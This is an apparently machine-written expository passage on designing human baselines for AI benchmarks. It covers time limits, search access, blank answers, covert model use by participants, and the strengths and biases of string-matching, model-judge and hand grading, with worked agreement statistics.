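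GPT-5.5 was instead limited to ten searches per question. When the researchers raised this limit to 20 for two other models on a sample of 100 questions, one model's accuracy fell by one point and the other's rose by four. The search limit therefore probably affected those models much less than the 30-minute limit affected people, but the researchers did not include GPT-5.5 in this test.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) required human searchers to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, and set no maximum time. Its 335 questions depend on facts published in the 90 days before it was built. The searchers solved 31% of the questions they tried. Under the same rule, they solved 30% of questions from BrowseComp, an older benchmark of facts that are hard to find online.

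A minimum time raises the score by stopping people from quitting early. It also makes a blank answer more informative, because someone who has searched for two hours has at least tried. Other designers use money to discourage quitting. ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, paid people for each task they solved. About 70% of the questions in both sets remained unsolved, though, and a two-hour minimum doesn't show whether people could have solved more in a day.

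Item selection can also build a time limit into a benchmark. Three people tried each candidate question for *LiveBrowseComp*, and the designers discarded it if any of them solved it within 30 minutes. A baseline with a 30-minute limit, like the one for K-BrowseComp, would therefore be close to zero on the remaining questions, however good the participants were. So the 15% and 31% figures don't show which benchmark is harder.

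The human figures for *LiveBrowseComp* were collected to compare its difficulty with that of BrowseComp, and they support that comparison. People solved almost the same share of both sets under the same rule, so the new questions are probably about as hard for people as the old ones. Models scored between 51% and 77% on BrowseComp but between 28% and 43% on the new questions, so something other than general difficulty must explain their drop. The best model's 43% against the human 31% does not show that it searches better than people can, because the people were free to stop after two hours.

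A rule against stopping early is the equivalent, for a model, of a minimum time for a person. Lee and colleagues tested a Korean model, A.X-4.0, that averaged only 1.4 of its ten permitted searches on the questions it failed. Under the two-hour rule, a person who stopped that early would have had to keep searching.

### What participants may look up

Internet access raises scores most on items that ask for facts and least on items that need reasoning. Designers can forbid it, limit it or allow it freely. TruthfulQA allowed it freely for its questions about common misconceptions and suggested spending two minutes on each. *Seek-and-Solve* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) limited it for DailyClue, a benchmark about drawing conclusions from details in everyday photographs. Six undergraduates answered 50-item questionnaires and could run a few text searches to recall a fact, such as the location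 of a landmark they had recognized, but not to solve the problem itself. They could not use language models or reverse image search, which finds other copies of a picture online.

The students scored 45.5% overall, with 70.7% on spatial relationships but only 19.3% on identifying where a photograph was taken. Reverse image search would probably have raised the location score a lot without helping on a question about whether a door is blocked. Banning it makes sense for a test of reasoning from visual clues. The rule on text searches is harder to apply, because people can honestly disagree about whether a search recalls a fact or solves the problem. Only three students answered each questionnaire, so one person interpreting the rule loosely could noticeably change the average.

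Even without a search tool, a model has an advantage over a person without the internet, because it learned much of the web's content in training. *LiveBrowseComp* measured how much this helps by removing all tools. MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, while people without a search engine would presumably have answered hardly any. On the new questions about recent facts, every model scored below 2% without tools. A test without internet access therefore largely compares memory. To compare search skill, a designer has to give both sides a search engine and ask about things that neither already knows.

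Calculators and notes also have counterparts for models. The counterpart of a calculator is a tool that runs computer code, which the models in *LiveBrowseComp* had, and the counterpart of scrap paper is the model's written-out reasoning. People without paper have to hold every intermediate result in their heads, which hardly matters for a question about a single fact but can lead to wrong answers on a long calculation or a puzzle with many conditions. A test favors whichever side can write out its steps, as when a model reasons at length while people work in their heads, or when people take notes while the model must answer immediately.

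### Blank answers and expired time

When someone runs out of time, the test designer can count the item as wrong, leave it out of the score, or require an answer. Parrish and colleagues hid the story after 90 seconds, gave workers another 30 seconds to select an option, and counted a missing answer as wrong. Kang and colleagues left out the 36 of 24,000 online trials that had no valid answer. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) gave 63 students up to two minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct, and then required a decision.

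Different rules for handling unanswered items can produce quite different scores. Suppose someone faces 100 two-option items, gets 70 right and 20 wrong, and runs out of time on ten. The score is 70% if those ten count as wrong and 78% if they are left out. If the person has to guess, it will be about 75%. On free-answer items a forced guess is rarely right, so the score would stay near 70%.

Leaving out unanswered items is the riskiest rule, because people tend to run out of time on hard items, so the score covers only the easier ones. The same rule also has to apply to models. Kang and colleagues removed people's missing answers but counted models' unusable responses, such as refusals, as wrong. This made no practical difference, since both made up less than 0.2% of the total, but it would if either were common.

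Letting people leave questions blank affects scores even when time is not short, because some people will guess and others won't. In K-BrowseComp, the human searchers left 73% of the questions blank, while GPT-5.5 declined to answer 17%. The searchers were right on 9 of the 16 questions they answered (56%), and GPT-5.5 was right on 26 of 50 (52%). GPT-5.5's large lead in overall accuracy therefore comes from answering more questions. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, both would score two points.

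People may well have answered only the questions they found easiest, so this does not prove that they would stay as reliable if they answered more. But it is a good reason to report right, wrong and blank answers separately, as Lee and colleagues do, and to give people and models the same instructions, so that if people may leave a blank, the model is told it may answer "I don't know".

### Implausibly fast answers

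An answer given faster than anyone could read the question must be a guess or a slip. In the part of HumanVQA with longer lists of options, one participant had a median response time of 0.1 seconds, while everyone else's was between 1.8 and 8.6 seconds. Kang and colleagues excluded this participant, who scored 30% when guessing would give about 25%. With 34 people in the group, the exclusion raised the human average by about half a percentage point.

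The exclusion is easy to defend because the gap in speed was so wide. A cut-off closer to normal response times would start to remove people who answer quickly because they know the answer, which would lower the baseline. A sensible cut-off depends on the item, since people need more time to read a long paragraph than to recognize a familiar face. Models have no equivalent rule because they can answer correctly almost at once.

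### Covert use of language models

Most baseline studies now forbid participants from using language models, but a ban alone relies on participants' honesty. K-BrowseComp and DailyClue both have this rule, and neither paper describes any check that participants complied. If some participants do use a model, the human baseline will partly measure the performance of language models, which it is meant to be compared with.

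The size of the error is easy to estimate. If people would honestly score h, the model they consult scores m, and they copy its answer on a share c of the items, the recorded score is

(1 − c)h + cm

Copying a model's answers can move the human score towards the model's and shrink the difference that the study is meant to measure. On K-BrowseComp, people scored 15% and GPT-5.5 scored 43%. If honest searchers would score 15%, a group that copied GPT-5.5 on 30% of the questions would score about 23%. Copying can also lower the human score. On DailyClue's questions about spatial relationships, the students scored 70.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.3%, so copying 30% of the answers would bring the students down to about 68%.

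It is uncertain how often participants in baseline studies use language models to answer questions. The best-known estimate is for summarization. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues, in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated in 2023 that about 30% of crowdworkers used a language model to summarize a text when nobody had told them not to. Asking them not to and making it harder to copy and paste cut this share by about half. The share may be lower for short questions that people enjoy, because summaries are tedious to write and easy for a chatbot. But it may be higher today, because far more people use these models than in 2023. Volunteers have no financial reason to use a model, but some will still want an impressive score.

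The surest way to prevent outside help is to watch people work. Kang and colleagues tested 20 of their participants in person, and guided search was the easiest condition for both this group and the online group. Researchers can use a small supervised group to check a larger unsupervised one. If the unsupervised group scores much higher on the same items, outside help is one possible reason.

The format can also make cheating impractical. HumanVQA's participants typically moved on from an image after two or three seconds, even when they could look for as long as they liked, and the image was not shown again. That leaves little opportunity to show it to a chatbot. For text, designers can disable copying, display the question as a picture, and record when a participant leaves the page, but someone with a phone can get around all of these measures. A tight time limit also makes it harder to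 consult a model, but it lowers honest participants' scores too.

Attention checks don't reliably detect participants who use a language model, because the model will usually pass any check that a careful reader would. Bonuses may make the problem worse. Parrish and colleagues paid $0.15 per task and $0.40 more per correct answer, which is a good way to encourage effort under supervision but also rewards anyone who gets the answer elsewhere.

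Wrong answers are better evidence than right ones that a participant copied from a model. People who know a fact will give the same correct answer, so a correct answer doesn't indicate where it came from. But if a participant repeatedly gives the same unusual wrong answers as a popular model on free-answer items, copying is a likely explanation. A designer can make copying easier to detect by including a few items that people find easy and that current models are known to get wrong in a distinctive way. Some honest people will make the same mistake once or twice, so a single match should not be enough to exclude anyone.

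## Grading answers automatically

Hand grading is slow, so many benchmark designers use software to grade free-form answers. Some programs compare the words of each answer with the answer key by fixed rules, and others use a language model to judge whether the answer matches the key. Both methods make mistakes, and mistakes that affect people's answers more than a model's will distort the comparison between people and the model.

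### From typed answer to score

The software begins with normalisation, which removes differences that shouldn't matter. *SQuAD* (2016), a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages, set the usual rules, which are to ignore capital letters, punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". These rules are crude, since removing punctuation turns 3.5 into 35 and removing articles turns "vitamin A" into "vitamin". They also don't cover different date formats. In an example from *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), string matching marks "September 8, 2010" wrong because the answer key has "8 September 2010".

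The next step is the comparison. Exact match gives one point if the normalised answer is identical to a key answer and zero otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision (P), the share of the answer's words that are in the key, with recall (R), the share of the key's words that are in the answer:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the key is "Mark Twain" and someone writes "Twain", P is 1 and R is 1/2, so F1 is 2/3. When an item has several key answers, the software uses whichever gives the highest score. Here are some other answers to the same item:

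| Answer | Correct? | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the Mark Twain! | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Twain | yes | 0 | 0.67 |
| Mark Twian | yes, misspelt | 0 | 0.50 |
| Mark Twain, who was then still Samuel Clemens | yes | 0 | 0.40 |
| Samuel Clemens | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Shania Twain | no | 0 | 0.50 |

The Canadian singer scores higher on token F1 than the most informative answer in the table. Real benchmarks have the same problem. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) describes a question about what, besides sunshine, is typical of the weather in Southern California. The answer in the key is "infrequent rain". The answer "rain" is wrong but scores 0.67, the same as "Twain" above, so no pass mark could separate the two. Bulian and colleagues also collected over 23,000 human judgements of answers to SQuAD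 questions. People considered the answer and the key equivalent in 55% of the pairs that did not match exactly.

### Why people lose more marks

People make typing errors, and one wrong letter makes an answer fail exact match. They choose their own units. Bulian and colleagues found an answer of "0.5–1.4 m" that scored zero against a key of "50–140 cm". They also add explanations, hedges and jokes. Above all, people usually haven't seen the benchmark's other answers, while a model trained on thousands of them has learned how long an answer should be and whether to include a first name.

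An experiment on models shows how much this familiarity helps. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) gave 12 systems 301 questions from the NQ-Open benchmark and graded the answers by hand. They tested one of the systems, an early OpenAI model called InstructGPT, both with and without 64 sample questions and answers in its prompt.

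| System | Exact match | Graded by hand |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no samples | 12.6% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, 64 samples | 33.9% | 75.8% |
| EMDR², a specialised question-answering system | 53.2% | 73.1% |

The samples raised InstructGPT's exact-match score by 21 points but its true accuracy by only about four, so most of the apparent gain came from learning the format. Without samples, InstructGPT ranked last of the 12 by exact match but level with one of the best specialised systems by hand grading. A participant in a baseline study is in much the same position. People seldom write as much as a chatbot, so exact match probably lowers their scores by less than 59 points, but the loss could easily be larger than the gap between people and a model.

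On SQuAD, people scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on token F1, and most of the mismatches were over inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". Bulian and colleagues later measured LUKE, then the top model on SQuAD's leaderboard, at 89.8% on exact match. LUKE's 13-point lead is weak evidence that it reads better than people, because the human answers came from a different part of the benchmark and each had fewer key answers to match. SQuAD's designers had taken each human answer from the answer key and compared it with the remaining answers.

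### Longer keys and stricter forms

The simplest remedy is to add more correct answers to the key. When Bulian and colleagues used all of SQuAD's key answers, three per question on average, instead of one, three models' F1 scores rose by about 7.5 points each. A designer can't foresee every correct answer, so it helps to read the rejected answers, add any correct ones to the key, and regrade all the answers. Kamalloo and colleagues did this, as did van Noord and Voors with their Dutch puzzles. The additions have to include correct answers from both people and models, or the new key will favour whichever group's answers the designer read.

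A key can also be a pattern that allows for variations, such as an optional first name. Kamalloo and colleagues found that hand grading still raised scores by an average of 9.9 points on an older benchmark with such keys, compared with an average of 24 points over exact match on NQ-Open.

Another option is to restrict what people can type. Instructions such as "give the surname only" or "answer in metres" have no drawback as long as people and models both get them. A form can go further and ask for a number, a date or a choice from a list. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) uses such forms to test models on 142 questions about the rules Australian doctors must follow. Of the 228 answer fields, 85 take yes or no, 103 take a number, 14 offer a published list of options and only 26 accept free text. An answer counts as correct only if every field matches the key. Epstein estimates that with more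 lenient normalisation, only 20 of the 458 wrong answers on items with free text would have been marked correct.

Yes-or-no fields and lists make guessing possible. Epstein therefore also reports a score adjusted for chance, averaging over items

(s − g) / (1 − g)

where s is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and g is the probability of guessing correctly. The adjustment leaves the best model at 92.7% but lowers the weakest from 51.5% to 45.6%. For human participants, a form has the further advantage that it can refuse a badly formatted date while the person is still there to correct it. It suits numbers and dates much better than names, since a list of possible authors would give away the answer.

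### Asking a language model

A model judge can recognise that "Samuel Clemens" and "Mark Twain" are the same man. Its prompt usually contains the question, the key, the answer to be graded and instructions. Kamalloo and colleagues simply asked, "Is candidate correct?" *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) uses a prompt that begins "You are a teacher grading a quiz" and also supplies an incorrect answer for comparison. More careful prompts include a rubric, a set of written rules for awarding marks. The rubric in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), for example, requires the judge to reject contradictions and invented facts but accept vague answers that are still correct.

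The judge then returns a verdict in a fixed form. *SimpleQA Verified*, Epoch AI's page about a benchmark of 1,000 short factual questions, gives the options as correct, incorrect and not attempted. "Not attempted" separates refusals from errors, which matters because models differ greatly in how often they refuse. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for errors, and the average refusal rate fell from 15% to under 1%.

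To find out whether a judge is any good, researchers have people grade a sample of the same answers without seeing its verdicts. The simplest measure is the percentage of answers on which they agree, but this can look high by luck. Two graders who each accept 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

where A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

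*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about legislation, reports enough detail to calculate kappa. The judge and the human graders both accepted 61.2% of the answers and both rejected 27.1%, so they agreed on 88.3%. The human graders accepted 72.0% and the judge 62.1%, so E, the agreement expected by chance, is 55.3% and kappa is 0.74. That would normally count as good agreement. But the judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of the answers and wrongly accepted only 0.9%, so it put accuracy almost ten points too low. Kappa doesn't show the direction of the errors, so a designer should also report how often the judge errs in each direction.

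### How accurate the judges are

On short factual answers, recent model judges usually agree with people about 90% of the time. *ListQA* (2026) reports 92.8% agreement on 3,313 list elements, and *The Curious Case* reports 92% on short answers. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with human graders on 90% to 93% of answers, depending on which model wrote them. Two people may agree with each other more often than either agrees with the judge. In *Training language models to be warm*, the two human graders gave the same verdict on 95.7% of 235 answers, while GPT-4o agreed with one on 90.2% and the other on 86.0%.

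Agreement can be much worse on answers that are less clear-cut. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested an assistant that answers students' questions about policy. On a scale from 0 to 2, people rated the correctness of its answers 1.24 on average and GPT-5.4 rated it 1.44. The kappa between the two sets of ratings was only 0.14.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared the main kinds of grader on one set of answers, most of them from chatbots. Volunteers looked up the facts for 400 of the answers. The table shows how much credit each grader withheld from correct answers and how much it gave to wrong ones. BEM is a small language model that Bulian and colleagues trained on their human judgements.

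| Grader | Credit withheld from correct answers | Credit given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82% | 1% |
| Token F1 | 67% | 7% |
| Accept if the key appears anywhere in the answer | 28% | 6% |
| BEM | 15% | 40% |
| Model judge, right or wrong | 20% | 3% |
| Model judge, five-point scale | 16% | 7% |

The model judges were far better than exact match but still withheld 16% to 20% of the credit that correct answers deserved. Many of these errors came from the answer key. In earlier tests, Feng and colleagues collected 26 correct answers that the dataset's labels marked wrong. Judges given only the key scored them about 0.3 out of 1 on average, while judges also given facts retrieved from Wikipedia scored them between 0.65 and 0.78. Feng and colleagues then built a grader that accepts answers matching the key and checks the rest against such facts. It withheld only 8% of the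 deserved credit. However, the plain right-or-wrong judge made fewer errors than this grader on answers that the dataset had marked correct.

### Length, style and the judge's own relatives

Long answers can mislead a judge. Without samples, InstructGPT tended to write long answers padded with extra information, some of it invented. When Kamalloo and colleagues also used InstructGPT as the judge, it marked 77.1% of these answers correct, compared with 71.4% by hand. It marked 67.8% of the same model's shorter answers, written with samples, correct, compared with 75.8% by hand, so it ranked the two sets in the wrong order. InstructGPT wrote both sets, so favouritism towards its own answers can't explain the error. Length and added detail are likelier causes. GPT-4 wrongly accepted only 9 of the unsupported answers, compared with InstructGPT's 30, and newer judges are presumably better.

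Feng and colleagues review other research showing that judge models favour their own output and that the order of presentation affects their judgements. *Blind Men and the Elephant* includes a small test of the first bias. GPT-5.6 Sol's grades were 2.0 points higher than people's on its own answers and 0.9 to 1.5 points higher on those of three other models. The difference suggests favouritism but is too small to prove it. A model can also grade its own answers too harshly. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval*, Knight, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) had a Qwen model grade its own answers, then had a newer OpenAI model regrade them. Of the 94 definite grades that changed, 84 went from incorrect to correct.

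A simple way to correct for order effects is to ask for two verdicts, with the answer and the key swapped the second time, and average them, as *Judge's Verdict* (2025) does. A designer can counter favouritism by using judges from different companies, but this doesn't fully protect human participants, because every judge is a language model and may prefer the way language models write.

The studies above tested judges on answers from models, and the closest evidence about human answers comes from education. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), people reviewed an AI system's grading of 3,851 answers and found 10.67% of its evaluations incorrect, although over 90% of its scores were within a point of the reviewer's. Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) found in *CHiL(L)Grader* that models trained to grade students' short answers produced confidence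 figures of about 99% even when their grades were wrong. After correcting these figures, the researchers could have the software grade 35% to 65% of the answers at an expert standard, and they sent the rest to teachers. A baseline study could divide its grading in the same way.

### The same judges for people and models

*LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used model judges to grade both human and model answers. Its questions require laboratory decisions, such as how to interpret an odd pattern on a chromatography plate and what to do about it. Five undergraduates and five PhD participants answered 100 questions on organic synthesis, and eight models answered the same ones. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded every answer from 0 to 3 with its source hidden. Experts wrote a rubric for each question describing what an answer at each score would contain.

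The judges also had to score only the first substantive claim or complete procedure, and ignore later alternatives unless these contradicted it or were dangerous. This stops anyone from gaining marks by listing every possible cause. The models had an advantage because they were told to give one main cause and one solution, while the participants were asked only to be direct and concise.

| Answers from | GPT-5.5's grades | Gemini 3.1 Pro's grades | Average |
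|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 30.3% | 31.7% | 31.0% |
| PhD participants | 44.1% | 47.8% | 45.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.2% | 44.2% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.7% | 45.2% | 43.5% |

Both judges scored the PhD participants highest, but the participants' lead over Claude Opus 4.7 was 0.9 points with one judge and 3.6 with the other. A study with a single judge could have reported either a virtual tie or a modest human lead. GPT-5.5 gave its own answers lower grades than Gemini gave them, so there was no sign that it favoured its own answers.

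Li and colleagues also had two experts regrade about a fifth of Claude Opus 4.7's answers on the full benchmark. The judges' average was within half a point of the experts' average on 98% of them. The experts did not regrade any human answers, so the check can't show whether the judges were equally accurate on those. A chemist who names the right remedy in four words but leaves out the reason that the rubric asks for may get a lower mark than a model that writes a full paragraph, even if the chemist knows the reason. Regrading even 50 of the participants' answers by hand would have helped to show how accurate the judges were on them.

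### Errors that repeat

Grading errors tend to cluster on particular items. In Knight and colleagues' work with LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about details from long chat histories, two people checked the newer model's grades on a random sample of 100 answers. The verdicts they settled on matched the model's in 92 of the 99 definite cases, with a kappa of 0.81. They also checked some answers chosen for other reasons, bringing the total to 125 answers and 14 disagreements.

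Five of those 14 came from a single question. Each time, the answering model wrote that it had found nothing relevant in the chat history, then gave general advice that happened to contain the key answer. The judge accepted all five because they contained the right words, but the human graders rejected them because the model gave little sign of having found the information.

Errors like these don't average out as a study adds participants. If a judge or a key wrongly rejects a common correct answer to one item in a 100-item test, everyone who gives that answer loses a point, whether there are ten participants or a thousand. For the same reason, a designer learns more about a judge by checking 100 answers to 100 different items than by checking 100 answers to the same five. The designer can list the distinct answers to each item, with the number of people who gave each one, and check the most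 common rejected answers first.

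## Grading answers by hand

People can grade a few hundred short answers in a day or two, so a small baseline study doesn't need grading software. Researchers also need hand grades to check the software. But graders make mistakes too, and if they know whether a person or a model wrote an answer, those mistakes can favour one over the other.

### A sound procedure

A designer who wants to compare people with models should:

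1. write the rubric before anyone sees an answer;
2. put the people's and the models' answers in one list, in random order;
3. remove anything that shows who wrote each answer;
4. have two people grade the whole list without consulting each other;
5. keep their first verdicts, then settle disagreements by discussion or with a third grader;
6. publish the rubric, the answers and every verdict.

Graders write the rubric first because it is hard to set a fair rule while looking at an answer they would like to accept. It has to cover how specific an answer must be and how to treat spelling mistakes, second guesses and extra details. Quiz organisers have long needed such rules. Under the *Correctness Guidelines* (2025) of NAQT, which writes questions for quiz tournaments, a surname is usually enough but a first name usually isn't. Birth names and pseudonyms both count, so "Samuel Clemens" would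 be right when the key says "Mark Twain". Equivalent units also count, so the answer in metres that scored zero against a key in centimetres would have been correct. But *Bridge over San Luis Rey* is wrong for *The Bridge of San Luis Rey*, because players may drop only the article at the start of a title. *PEDANTS* (2024) adapts tournament rules to answers from machines. Under one of its rules, if the question is where the Eiffel Tower is and the key says "France", then "Europe" is wrong because it isn't specific enough.

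Graders also need to share one rubric. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people with experience of grading in business schools each wrote their own rubric before marking a model's answers to case-study questions. They often gave the same answer different amounts of credit. The study used independent rubrics so that they could be compared with an automated one, but in a baseline study, separate rubrics would mix disagreements about the rules with disagreements about the answers.

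Some answers will fit no rule, and the graders can then write a new one and apply it to every answer to that item, including those they have already marked. With short answers, it is easiest to grade each distinct answer once. If nine people and two models wrote "the lungs", the graders see it on a single line, so they can't give it two different verdicts or tell who wrote it.

Discussion works well for disagreements caused by misreading a question, but in other disagreements the more confident grader may prevail. Having a third grader decide without seeing the first two verdicts avoids this problem. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a set of reporting requirements for AI evaluations, covers how the rubric treats partial answers and refusals, who the graders were, and how well they agreed. Publishing the individual verdicts as well lets readers recalculate the score under a stricter or looser rule.

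### Graders who know too much

Benchmark designers often do the grading themselves. They know the subject, but because they know what they meant by each question, they can easily miss a second reading that would make an answer outside the key correct. Accepting such an answer also means admitting that the key was incomplete. And a benchmark attracts more attention if people do well on it and models do badly. At least one grader should therefore be someone who didn't write the questions.

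Graders may be biased if they know whether a person or a model wrote an answer. A grader who reads "Roosevelt" from a person may assume that the person knew which Roosevelt, but mark the same answer from a model as too vague. Removing names helps, but graders may still recognise a chatbot by its full sentences and a person by the missing capitals. To reduce these differences, a designer can ask the models for short answers, put everything in lower case and correct obvious typing errors if the rubric forgives them. After grading, the graders can guess who wrote each answer in a sample, half from people and half from models. If they are right much more than half the time, they could still tell the two apart.

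### Measuring agreement

Cohen's kappa, which researchers use to check model judges, can also measure agreement between two human graders. The calculation again uses A, the observed agreement, and E, the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose two graders mark 200 answers. Both accept 150, both reject 30, and each accepts ten that the other rejects. They agree on 180 answers, so the observed agreement, A, is 0.90. Each grader accepts 160 answers, or 80%. If each accepted 80% at random, both would accept 64% of the answers (0.8 × 0.8) and both would reject 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so the agreement expected by chance, E, is 0.68. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. On a common scale, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial agreement and anything higher is almost perfect.

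Kappa becomes misleading when nearly all the answers are right, as they often are when people answer easy items. Suppose the graders both accept 180 of the 200 answers and disagree on the other 20, each accepting 10. They still agree on 90%, but E rises to 0.905 and kappa falls to −0.05, which would suggest they agree less often than by chance. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of people gave identical scores 97% of the time on one measure of conversation quality, but kappa was −0.01 because over 90% of conversations got full marks.

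One remedy is to report a second coefficient. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports Gwet's AC1 alongside kappa for this reason. AC1's estimate of chance agreement is low when one verdict dominates, and it comes to 0.85 and 0.89 on the two invented examples. Publishing the four counts (both accept, both reject, and the two kinds of split) is even better because readers can calculate any coefficient from them.

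How often graders agree depends partly on what they have to decide. For *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, two reviewers made yes-or-no decisions on separate criteria. Knight and colleagues also let graders answer "unsure" when checking answers about long chat histories, and left those verdicts out of the comparison. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest between question-answering programs in which three people rated each answer as definitely correct, possibly correct or definitely incorrect, and also recorded whether the question was ambiguous.

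| Study | What the graders decided | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BLUEX v2* | whether an answer meets one criterion | 94.5% | 0.82 |
| Knight and colleagues, random sample | correct or incorrect | 92.7% | 0.79 |
| Min and colleagues | definitely correct or not | 85.7% | 0.71 |
| Min and colleagues | which of the three ratings | 69.2% | 0.54 |
| Min and colleagues | whether the question is ambiguous | 61.3% | 0.23 |

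The three studies used different material, so the first two rows don't prove that their graders were more careful. The last three rows are easier to compare because they come from one project. People agreed fairly well on whether an answer was definitely correct, much less on the finer scale, and hardly at all on whether the question was ambiguous.

Agreement also depends on which answers are graded. When Knight and colleagues added answers they had picked for closer study, agreement between their graders fell from 92.7% to 85.8%. To find out how reliable the grades are overall, a designer has to measure agreement on a random sample. Even high agreement doesn't guarantee correct grades, because two graders can share a misconception.

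### A human baseline from one person

TruthfulQA is a small and well-documented example of hand grading. Its 817 questions invite false answers that many people believe, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) recruited one outside researcher to answer 250 randomly chosen questions, suggesting two minutes per question and allowing internet use. They marked 6% of the answers false, giving a human score of 94%. The best model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged careful answers, scored 58%.

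The three designers wrote the questions and the key and did all the grading. To keep themselves consistent, they chose one of 13 labels for each answer instead of a score. They had fixed the score for each label before they graded anything, and an answer counted as true if its label was worth at least 0.5. Here are some of the labels:

| Label | Example | Score | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly true | A smashed mirror will shatter into a million pieces | 0.9 | true |
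| Unknown | "I have no comment" | 1.0 | true |
| Qualified truth | Unsure, but the harm from a falling penny depends on its speed | 0.8 | true |
| No truth value | "No", when the question is why veins look blue | 0.5 | true |
| Contradiction | Wash chicken before cooking it, but don't | 0.49 | false |
| Qualified lie | Unsure, but people use around 10% of their brains | 0.2 | false |

Because of the threshold, many disagreements between graders don't change the result. If one grader chooses "mostly true" and another "qualified truth", the answer counts as true either way. For about 80% of the answers, the graders found a reference answer that closely matched in meaning, so they rarely had to look anything up.

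The graders did not see which model or prompt had produced an answer. Lin and colleagues don't mention mixing the participant's answers in with the models', and those answers may have been easy to spot anyway. In one, the participant explains in two careful sentences why astronauts float although gravity still pulls on the space station, and the models of 2021 seldom wrote like that. Recognizing the source could have made the graders more generous to the participant, but hardly by enough to explain a 36-point lead.

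Lin and colleagues marked 6% of the participant's answers wrong. They suspect that about 2% of all answers were disagreements with their own view and that the other 4% were mistakes, so an outside grader might have put the score at 96%. A bigger limitation is that testing one person can't show how much scores vary between people. Another researcher might have scored 85%, and someone without the internet could have scored much less.

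### How the automatic metrics treated the participant

Lin and colleagues also tested whether software could have done the grading. Three of their metrics compare an answer with the true and false reference answers and label it true or false according to the closest match. ROUGE counts shared words, BLEURT is a small model trained to rate similarity, and a version of GPT-3 is used to classify whether two answers mean the same thing. A fourth metric, GPT-judge, is a version of GPT-3 trained on about 22,000 labelled answers to the benchmark's questions, none of them from the participant.

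| Metric | Agreement with hand grades on the participant's answers |
|---|---|
| ROUGE | 71.7% |
| BLEURT | 72.1% |
| GPT-3 comparing meanings | 81.0% |
| GPT-judge | 89.5% |
| Marking every answer true | 94% |

The trivial rule in the last row needs no software and beats all four metrics, so an agreement of 89.5% is less impressive than it seems.

The table also bounds the score each metric could have given the participant. ROUGE disagreed with the hand grades on 28.3% of the answers. Only 6% of the answers were false, so even if ROUGE marked all of those as true, it must have marked more than 22% of all answers as false when they were true. Its score for the participant would therefore be between 66% and 78%. By the same reasoning, GPT-judge's score would be between 83.5% and 95.5%.

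GPT-judge came much closer to the hand-graded score for the best model, giving it 57.2% against 58.1%. It had trouble with long and carefully worded answers, and it rejected the participant's explanation of why astronauts float and a statement that the ugly duckling becomes a swan in a fictional tale. A metric that works on models' answers can still lower a person's score, so a designer has to check it separately on people's answers.

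### When graders can reasonably disagree

Some answers in Natural Questions, a benchmark built from real Google searches, were neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. Annotators had looked in a Wikipedia article for the passage that answered each search, and for a short answer inside it. In *Natural Questions*, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues checked 139 of these examples. Four experts judged each one independently, then met and agreed on a single verdict. They called an answer correct if it was clearly so beyond reasonable doubt, and wrong if there was no convincing evidence for it. They called it "correct (but debatable)" if it could satisfy a reasonable person but another might reasonably doubt it.

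| Verdict | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59% | 51% |
| Correct but debatable | 31% | 33% |
| Wrong | 10% | 16% |

Kwiatkowski and colleagues counted debatable answers as correct and reported that 90% of the long answers and 84% of the short ones were right. Counting debatable answers as wrong would have lowered the figures to 59% and 51%. The experts who graded the answers were four of the benchmark's designers and had written the annotators' instructions, so they had some reason to prefer the higher figures. But they published the shares of correct, debatable and wrong answers, so readers can apply the stricter rule.

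There is also evidence that the middle category, "debatable", reflects real disagreement rather than the experts' reluctance to decide. The researchers had 24 more annotators look at each example. When over 80% of the annotators found an answer on the page, the experts had overwhelmingly judged the original answer correct. When fewer than 20% did, the experts had usually judged it wrong. They had judged most of the cases in between debatable.

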